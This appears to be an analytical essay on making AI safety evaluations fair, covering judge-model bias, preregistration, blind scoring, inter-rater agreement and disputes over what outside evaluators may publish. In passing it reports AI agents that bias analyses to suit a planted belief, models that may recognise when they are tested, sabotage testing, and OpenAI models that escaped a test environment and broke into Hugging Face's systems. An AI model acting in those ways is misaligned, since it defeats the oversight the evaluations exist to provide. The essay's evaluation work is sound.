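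The teams' underlying brain maps agreed more closely than their yes-or-no answers did. This is a reason to publish an AI evaluation's rates and counts as well as its verdict.

Neither study shows that the teams found what they hoped to find. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the team leaders for their opinions before they saw the data. The correlation between those opinions and the teams' results was only 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.49. Opinions given after the analysis matched the results better, which suggests that the analysts changed their minds in response to the evidence.

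Two analyses of the same experiment disagree about whether researchers' views affected their findings. Seventy-one teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. According to *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the researchers' prior preferences did not explain the difference. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and reported that teams that favoured immigration found more positive effects, while teams that opposed it found more negative ones. An earlier version of that paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, adds that other participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views.

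A reply, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traces the finding to a coding error that left out four teams whose results contradicted it. With those teams restored, the link is no longer statistically significant. The reply also attributes the finding to the choice of outcome variable and weighting, which makes the dispute another example of analytic freedom. For now, there is good evidence that honest analysts disagree widely, but only weak evidence that their beliefs determine what each of them finds when they are given the same data.

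Researchers can assign beliefs to AI analysts, which they cannot do with people. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data after instructions that gave them a belief for the hypothesis, a belief against it or no stated belief. The agents with opposing beliefs tried different analyses and then picked results that suited their belief. Their results still overlapped a great deal, so the instructions shifted the answers but did not fully determine them. The effect remained in analyses that had passed a review for major errors. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that AI analysts with different methodological leanings reach different but defensible conclusions.

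Developers and coordinators can use AI agents to analyse the results of safety evaluations. One sentence in an agent's instructions about what the initiator expects could bias the analysis, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would approve it.

### Judge models and familiar answers

A judge model can favour one developer even though it has no career or funding to protect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it, so the answer's quality cancelled out.

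All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (1.18 to 1.26). Revealing the names reduced this preference by about 0.09 places. In longer simulated consultations with patients, the preference was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a milder preference for related models' answers. They used four older families of downloadable models, and no judge marked its own answers. When judges chose between two answers, each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other families' judges.

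Measuring a judge's bias by how much more it supports its own family than the others can easily mislead, because some families write better answers. By that method the Qwen judge looked very biased and the Yi judge hardly biased at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same lift.

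Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the statistical link by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the preference. If familiarity is responsible, removing names cannot solve the problem, because the judge is reacting to the wording.

However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children and so closer to safety testing, found no strong sign that its judge models were more lenient towards models from their own families. Judges may rely less on taste when they decide whether an answer is acceptable than when they rank eight competent answers. If so, the risk of bias in the invented example would be in the 40 ambiguous runs, not the 20 clear ones.

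A judge model might also protect its maker's reputation. In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored how favourable each response was, then checked whether models were more favourable to their own maker than other models were, and more favourable to their own maker than to other companies. On a scale where 0 is no partiality and 1 is total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

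For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. This could be progress, but Finke and Casper note that newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

Finke and Casper found that models acting as judges did not favor responses from their own company's models, and suggest that a judge would first have to work out which company's model had written a response. Ansari and colleagues' results show that a preference can remain even when the names are removed. Both findings can be right, since Finke and Casper's judges followed a detailed rubric about tone and completeness, while Ansari and colleagues' judges also gave an overall opinion of quality. A coordinator can reasonably use a company's model to score anonymous transcripts against a strict rubric, with checks, but should not ask it whether that company's risk report is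 convincing.

### Registering the plan

Preregistration limits analytic freedom by making researchers choose before they know how each choice will affect the result. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers first list the exact version, settings and budget of every model and the full text of every prompt. They then name the judge model and its instructions, and state how they will handle failed or refused runs and which result will count as support for their hypothesis. They also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, and confirm that they have not started collecting data. They can add later ideas if they label them as exploratory.

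In the invented example, the plan would specify whether ambiguous runs count and whether suspicious runs are kept. It could also set rules for elicitation, though these are hard to specify in full because engineers learn as they go. Vaccaro allows staged plans with rules such as moving to harder tasks if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. A coordinator could similarly require engineers to keep improving the tools until several changes in a row bring no gain, regardless of the results they are getting.

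Finke and Casper's study illustrates preregistration and one of its gaps. They registered their hypotheses and method after choosing the models and news stories, and they reported a later comparison of individual models separately, as unregistered. But they had used a Google model to help select the stories before registering. Nothing suggests that this biased the results in Google's favor, but registration alone could not have ruled that out.

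John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little value for experiments that cost a dollar and take thirty seconds. Vaccaro counters that people can most easily search for a pleasing result when each attempt costs almost nothing. The harder problem is that a developer could run the whole study in private, find the analysis that looks best and register that one. Because the template includes questions about pilot tests, the developer would have to lie to hide this, which may deter some people. A coordinator can do better by keeping the final scenarios to itself until everyone has signed the plan.

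Evidence on preregistration from other fields is encouraging but indirect. In the comparisons that Vaccaro cites, preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than ordinary papers. Those comparisons include registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. It is hard to tell how much of the difference arises because preregistration limits researchers' choices in the analysis. Journals also reject fewer disappointing results when they use registered reports, and the researchers who choose this format may be more careful or test riskier ideas.

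A registered plan can also be one-sided. Silberzahn and colleagues note that preregistration would not have prevented the spread in their 29 teams' results, because each team could have registered its own defensible analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several analyses of complex data, preferably by more than one team. In the invented example, the initiator and the developers could register all four calculations and agree that the model passes only if every result is below 3%, or that a split result triggers more testing.

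No plan will list every decision. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 analytical choices from AI analysts' work, and that about a third fell outside the categories the researchers had prepared. The coordinator therefore needs a dated log in which anyone who departs from the plan explains why, ideally before seeing how the change affects the score.

### Scoring without names or expectations

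For blind scoring, someone outside the scoring team replaces the names of models and companies with codes, puts all transcripts in the same format and shuffles them. The scorers receive the rubric but are not told the hypothesis or whether the initiator expects danger. They submit their scores before anyone reveals the codes. Silberzahn and colleagues used this approach to build their data set, having two people who did not know the research question rate the players' skin tone from photographs. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92.

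AI transcripts are harder to disguise than photographs. A transcript may include the model's name or its recognisable way of formatting lists, and the scenario may reveal the company. The UK institute's scenarios, for instance, presented the model as an assistant working inside Anthropic. The coordinator can ask scorers to guess the developer after scoring. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the report should include that.

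Hiding the hypothesis can also be difficult, since scorers can infer what the study is about from a rubric full of signs of deception. Adding transcripts of ordinary work, and some in which the coordinator has planted a violation, makes scorers' expectations a less reliable guide and shows which scorers flag too much or too little.

The remedy for bias in judge models is to use several from different companies. Barring each judge from marking its own family would give each developer a different panel, and some panels would be stricter. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced one. Using the same panel for everyone and publishing each judge's marks separately lets readers see whether a judge marks its own family more generously than the other judges do.

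Any comparison of two answers also needs to be run in both orders. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. They counted these reversals as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had.

### Two raters and Cohen's kappa

Blindness does not make scorers consistent, so at least two people should mark the same transcripts independently. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor guide, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

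κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

For example, two raters might mark 100 transcripts. Both flag 20 as violations and both pass 65. The first rater alone flags another 10, and the second alone flags another 5. They agree on 85, so p_o is 0.85. The first rater flags 30% and the second 25%, so by chance both would flag 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the transcripts and both would pass 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The sum of these, p_e, is 0.60, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

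Correcting for chance agreement matters more when violations are rare. If two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts but only 8 of the same ones, they still agree on 97.6% of transcripts. Chance would give 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.39. A summary that reported "98% agreement" would hide that the raters disagreed on 24 of the 32 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

Reported agreement between raters is often modest. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers compared pairs of answers and agreed on 66.5% of them (kappa 0.482). The team excluded a third annotator, who had failed quality criteria set in advance, before analysing the judges' preferences. Excluding that person after seeing the results would have created another opportunity for bias. *CAREBench* reports a kappa of 0.55 between its weighted panel of judge models and human annotators, and 0.50 when all the judges counted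 equally.

The coordinator should calculate kappa before the raters discuss their disagreements, then have a third person settle them under a rule in the registered plan. Low agreement usually means the rubric needs better examples. High agreement does not prove the rubric is right, since two raters the initiator trained may share a mistaken idea of a violation.

### Keeping the test items secret

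A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, or adjust a safeguard to catch them, without making the model safer in general. An initiator who knows them can choose those that a favoured model handles well. The coordinator can therefore write more questions than it needs and publish some for practice, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. It can then draw the test questions at random from the rest, after the developers have submitted a fixed version of each model.

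Test items are much harder to keep secret when developers run the tests themselves. The items have to be on the company's computers, where staff can read them, so the coordinator has to assume that each item is no longer secret after one use. Releasing items shortly before the test and replacing them every round limits what developers can gain from seeing them, but replacing scenarios that take weeks to build is a lot of work.

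Critics also cannot object to a bad question they have never seen, which is a problem when items are hidden. One solution is to let a reviewer from each side of the dispute inspect the items before the test under a confidentiality agreement. The coordinator can publish the items after retiring them.

### When the coordinator sees only a summary

If a developer runs and scores the tests and reports only that "1.9% of valid runs contained violations", the coordinator cannot recover the 6.0% that another analyst would have reported from the same transcripts. The developer may not have lied, because it used "valid" to mean the 800 runs it kept and "violations" to mean only the clear ones.

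| What the developer sends | What the coordinator can check | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A summary rate | Whether the figure is below the limit | The exclusions, the rubric and the number of attempts |
| Counts for each category and exclusion | How other counting rules would change the rate | Whether each run is in the right category |
| Every transcript | The scoring and the reasons for exclusion | Whether the set is complete and comes from the agreed model |
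| Transcripts, system logs and access to repeat some tests | Completeness, the model version and whether the results recur | What the developer tried before the logs began |

The coordinator can rescore a developer's results only if it has the transcripts. The developer would deposit all of them, including those from failed and excluded runs, before its own staff scored any. The coordinator would then score a sample with its own blind raters and judge models and compare those scores with the developer's. The registered plan should specify how large a difference would lead the coordinator to rescore the whole set.

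The sample has to include transcripts that the judge model passed. In the UK institute's study, a judge flagged a small share of interactions as sabotage, and every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. Reporting the judge's marks without this review would have wrongly attributed sabotage to the models. But checking only flagged cases can't find violations the judge missed, so it can never raise the count. If the coordinator reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the judge passed and finds no violation, the true rate among such transcripts could still be about 1%, which is a lot when the limit is 3%.

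Even a full rescoring can miss weak elicitation, because nobody can tell from a transcript what the agent would have done with better tools. The coordinator needs to rerun some of the tests with more effort put into elicitation. If the company will not allow outside access, an engineer from the coordinator could watch the tests on site, or the company could give the reruns to an internal team that does not know the first team's results. That team would work for the same employer as the first, so its agreement with the first result would be weaker evidence than the coordinator's.

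## Who decides what the results mean and what is published?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

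Both descriptions are true of 1.97, and Anthropic had a reason to prefer the lower one. But someone who read only the public version could easily have assumed there was a comfortable gap. Even if a coordinator holds every transcript and checks every score, the wording of the summary can still change how readers understand the result.

### One set of figures, several conclusions

Anyone who summarises METR's own assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, faces a similar choice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and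 a half.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An initiator who fears runaway progress could therefore write that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, while one who wants reassurance could write that the increase may be as small as 10%. Because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, a summary that omitted the wider range would make the result look more certain than it is. In its overall judgement, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

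The estimate also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the recent acceleration, while the second would be a reason to doubt the 1.4.

A comparison with rivals can also hide a problem that is serious in absolute terms. Suppose one company's agents conceal something in 2% of test runs and two competitors' agents do so in 4% and 5%. The first company can truthfully announce that its agents conceal things no more than half as often as its competitors' agents. But if its agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day and behave as they did in the test, they will conceal something about 1,000 times a day. A critic would emphasize the 1,000, and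 a regulator with a fixed limit in mind might too.

People also easily mistake a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety. METR (2026) found an example when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model of its own, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which treated the lack of an answer as evidence of safety.

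METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had evaluated the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The lack of public reports, like a blank survey answer, is an absence of evidence. It is more informative than a blank answer because people had been using the model for some time and might well have noticed, but a company could have automated a field without disclosing it.

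A reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could accurately quote only the first finding, and a campaigner only the second.

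### Drafts, comments and headlines

Whoever writes the first draft decides which result opens the summary and which goes into an appendix. Reviewers mostly adjust what is already there. A comment from the developer may correct a mistake or soften a criticism, and someone who sees only the final text can't tell which it did.

METR dealt with this by publishing two versions of its review of the February report. The original review covered the report as METR first received it, and the updated one covered the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR recommended the original to readers. Anthropic could therefore improve its report in response to METR's criticism, and readers could still see what METR had criticized.

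The terms were stricter for a later review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring, but even an unused veto can affect a draft, because the writers know from the start whom they have to satisfy. Only the reviewers could know whether that happened, but disclosing the veto lets readers consider the possibility.

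Most people learn of a report from a press release, headline or blog post and never open it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's November assessment to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, might be less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its formal review, METR had called a crossing plausible. The two statements may differ partly because the review covered July's models and Cotra wrote in November. A journalist could still attribute either one to METR.

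A coordinator can't stop initiators, developers or its own staff from describing a study as they like. But it can publish a one-paragraph summary alongside the report and ask everyone involved to quote it in full in their announcements.

### Approval and redaction in METR's pilot

In METR's 2026 pilot, the companies could withhold their non-public information but had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to those conclusions.

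METR explained that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag each removal. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response, but did not ask for the companies' approval.

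In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that nobody had redacted, because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Each cut might be reasonable on its own, but METR describes the test of defensibility and relevance only for unflattering claims. If weak favourable claims did not have to pass it too, the cuts would make the companies look better than the evidence did. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that the omissions changed them. A coordinator could avoid this doubt by holding favourable and unfavourable claims to the same written standard.

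A list of what a company removed is more useful than a general assurance. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, an online forum user asked about the redactions. Sato, replying for METR, listed them: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none had affected the conclusions. The list at least let readers judge whether that was likely.

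### OpenAI's principles for assessors

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 22 September OpenAI published its priorities and principles for this work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its collaboration with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles.

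OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases at every stage, from training to release. Each safety case would consist of safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions about a model that can be tested against evidence. A claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, and a safety case should state its uncertainties and the remaining risk. Assessors would check the evidence, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and how its agents behave under realistic operating conditions.

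These requirements should make results harder to overstate. A test can disprove a specific claim such as "Our monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to copy model weights, under these conditions," while "Our agents are safe" is compatible with almost any finding. However, OpenAI still writes the claims, and a company that wants to pass can choose weaker ones.

Under the principles, developers get time before publication to fix what assessors find, and they can request redactions. The delay is easy to justify when the finding is a security hole. If an evaluator publishes a working jailbreak on the day it finds one, criminals can use it before engineers have blocked it. But a conclusion such as "this company's monitoring is inadequate" is much less useful to an attacker. If the same delay applies to both, the company can release its improvements and the criticism together, and readers will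 learn of a problem only once the company can say it is solved.

### The dispute over publication rights

Three weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its account relies mainly on two anonymous people familiar with the talks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

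The companies worried mainly about trade secrets, because an evaluator who works inside a company sees much more than one who tests a model from outside, and could take what they learn to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It therefore wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf.

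A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. If a new training method makes a model more capable and harder to supervise, an evaluator would struggle to explain the danger without describing the method. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how others examine them.

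In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. New firms still need Anthropic's approval to publish until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

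Anthropic has some reason to treat new evaluators differently from old ones, since a firm unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems is more likely to misread them or reveal something by accident. But a right to correct errors would address that concern. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block accurate criticism, and it applies to the new evaluators, which are the least able to resist it.

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some evaluators have much stronger rights than METR.

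### METR's October terms in practice

METR published its own approach to risk assessments on 14 October, and Anthropic announced the next day that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions. Both were right, because Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could remove non-public information that supported them.

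METR's terms add a right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. Three of METR's 2026 publications show how much the terms can differ, even for one evaluator.

| Publication | Could the company block it? | Could the company redact it? | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, May | No, but a company could withdraw first | Yes, its own non-public information | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
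| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Yes | Yes, any part | That there were none |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | No | Yes, any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, with a table of what METR could and could not discuss |

The November assessment was a hard test of the new terms. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed.

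Anthropic's reason for withholding its methods is serious. If they really have doubled the pace of progress, publishing them could help every competitor do the same, which someone worried about the pace would want to avoid. But the company also has a commercial interest in keeping them secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, on the very evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently. Because of the disclosure right, readers know how much evidence is missing, but someone with a different theory of what drives AI progress still can't test it against that evidence.

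### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Publication is meant to put some pressure on developers to fix problems. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that it does. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

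The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% depends heavily on how the study defines a response. To count as responding, a company had to announce a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly credit the evaluation. A developer that quietly fixed a fault after reading about it would count as not having responded. If companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. The study is good evidence that outsiders can rarely verify a response, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore evaluators. The researchers limit their conclusion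 to what is public.

Casper also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that developers publish follow-up reports on what evaluators tell them. A strict definition of "response" counts fewer responses, which makes the need for such reports look greater. This doesn't make the definition wrong, and the researchers stated it openly, but a second count that included probable but unacknowledged fixes would show how much the result depends on the definition.

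Better access will not settle what a finding means either. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, asks how to ensure useful results now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators in. An investigation at OpenAI illustrates the problem. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site studying how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

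Even inside the building, those investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them and on tools they could not fully trust. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### What would make interpretation fairer?

Editorial control by the coordinator is the most important protection against a developer that wants a softer report. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read the report before publication and redact sensitive information under a narrow definition. The evaluator would make the final decision on everything else and disclose whether any redaction was material. The definition will be hard to write because a paragraph can be both sensitive and embarrassing. The developer should at least have to give a reason for each redaction, so the evaluator can object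 to bad ones.

Editorial control does not stop a coordinator's own convictions from influencing the report. METR had published its concern about loss of control before the pilot, and once the companies could no longer approve the report, there were fewer checks on METR's judgement of what was "plausible". If an initiator also coordinates the study, full editorial control gives the final decision to the person whose views might bias the report. Someone else should then have editorial control, or it should come with a right of reply.

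A fixed comment period keeps a developer from delaying a report indefinitely. METR's one-week period seems long enough to correct factual errors, but not to fix a serious vulnerability. The coordinator can publish the conclusion after a week and withhold the technical details of an unfixed vulnerability for perhaps three months. It should also publish the developer's comments, or at least a list of the changes it made because of them. The initiator should receive the draft no earlier than the developers, and the coordinator should disclose the initiator's comments in the same way.

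Published dissents help most when the evidence is ambiguous. Brinsa notes that *most* of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. A reader would learn more from the minority's estimate and reasons than from an average of everyone's views. Developers and initiators could also be allowed to publish dissents, with a limit on length. But a company can quote the friendliest dissent and ignore the report. A coordinator can reduce this risk by requiring dissenters to say which registered analysis they reject and what result would have changed their minds.

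People can also write the conclusions before they know the results. In the argument over a factor of two, the protocol could specify that the summary will describe progress as "less than twice as fast" only if the whole confidence interval is below two, and as "about twice as fast, with considerable uncertainty" if the interval includes two. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have led to the second description, regardless of what anyone hoped for. In a study of several companies, the interpreters could also know the companies only as "Developer A" and "Developer B" until they had signed their conclusions.

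This works well for rates and poorly for broad judgements. Nobody can draft in advance every conclusion that might follow from weeks of interviews, and a description of a company's monitoring system will usually reveal which company it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, offers a partial answer in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It wants evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers have made. A precise claim settles beforehand what would count as failure. Cotra's objection still applies, since companies have made few claims about loss of control that are precise enough to falsify.

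Cotra's preferred remedy is to release the evidence so that others can interpret it. She argues that scientists outside the companies would weigh safety against speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain much less from faster progress than company staff would. She also points out that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. METR came fairly close to her ideal in its Hugging Face report, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can.

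However, releasing only part of the data can mislead people who offer rival interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. A sceptic who reanalysed the public figures in good faith would have disagreed with METR because of what Anthropic withheld.

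When the data have to stay secret, the coordinator can let two small teams read the unredacted evidence, one chosen by people who expect danger and one by people who don't. Both teams would work under the same confidentiality agreement, and each would write its own conclusions before seeing the other's. Readers still could not check the evidence, but they would know whether people with opposite expectations had drawn the same conclusion from it. The companies would object that every extra reader might leak the evidence, but the added risk from two or three more people seems acceptable. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

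## Which ties survive a formal separation of roles?

A coordinator can hold the protocol, score the transcripts and make the final decision on the report, and still hope that the developer will share its next model. Its donors may care about the answer. Its staff may have worked at the developer or be married to someone connected with it. These ties can influence people without anyone giving an instruction, so a contract that separates initiator, coordinator and developer does not remove them.

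A tie shows only that influence on the study was possible. Showing that the influence changed a finding requires more, such as a criticism that disappeared between drafts without new evidence, or two evaluators with different ties who interpreted the same transcripts differently. METR is a well-documented case, partly because it has disclosed a lot about itself.

### Hope of future access

An evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again in six months can work out which demands would make the next invitation less likely and decide not to make them, even if the company never threatens it. There will be no record of the company refusing these demands, because the evaluator never made them.

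METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships affected the design of its pilot with four companies, and gave the companies' option to withdraw silently as an example. The relationships therefore influenced the study before any company had seen a finding. One reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably true in most cases, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluation so publicly that losing a well-known evaluator would embarrass them.

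METR also depends on the companies for free computing credits. In a forum post that invited donations, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, listed free access among its conflicting incentives. She wrote that several companies provide it for research even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. With enough donations, METR could buy credits for released models, but it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased ones.

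Researchers could look for an effect by comparing companies that can withdraw access with companies that can't. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without their developers' help. If METR judged the same behaviour more harshly in those models than in OpenAI's or Anthropic's, access might be the reason. The comparison would be rough, because METR knows much more about models whose developers cooperate.

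Comparing the private reports that METR gave the four companies with the public one would be a more direct test. If a well-supported criticism appeared in a private report but not in the public one, and the company had not redacted it, METR must have dropped it for some other reason. An outsider bound by confidentiality could make this comparison without revealing any company's secrets.

### Donors and their convictions

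METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the grant also supported RAND, a policy research institute whose AI evaluation work focuses on misuse, while METR studies autonomous agents. METR now lists a wide range of other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

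METR's rule on donations from company staff has become stricter. When Barnes wrote her post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit would have allowed a large share of METR's budget to come from people whose employers it assessed. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

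A donor who fears a catastrophe can influence an evaluator's findings without dictating them, by choosing an organisation that already considers the danger urgent and renewing the grant if its work seems important. If an evaluator concluded that loss of control was not a serious risk, it would have trouble justifying another several million dollars to study it. Evaluators therefore have an incentive to raise alarm, or at least to conclude that more research is necessary.

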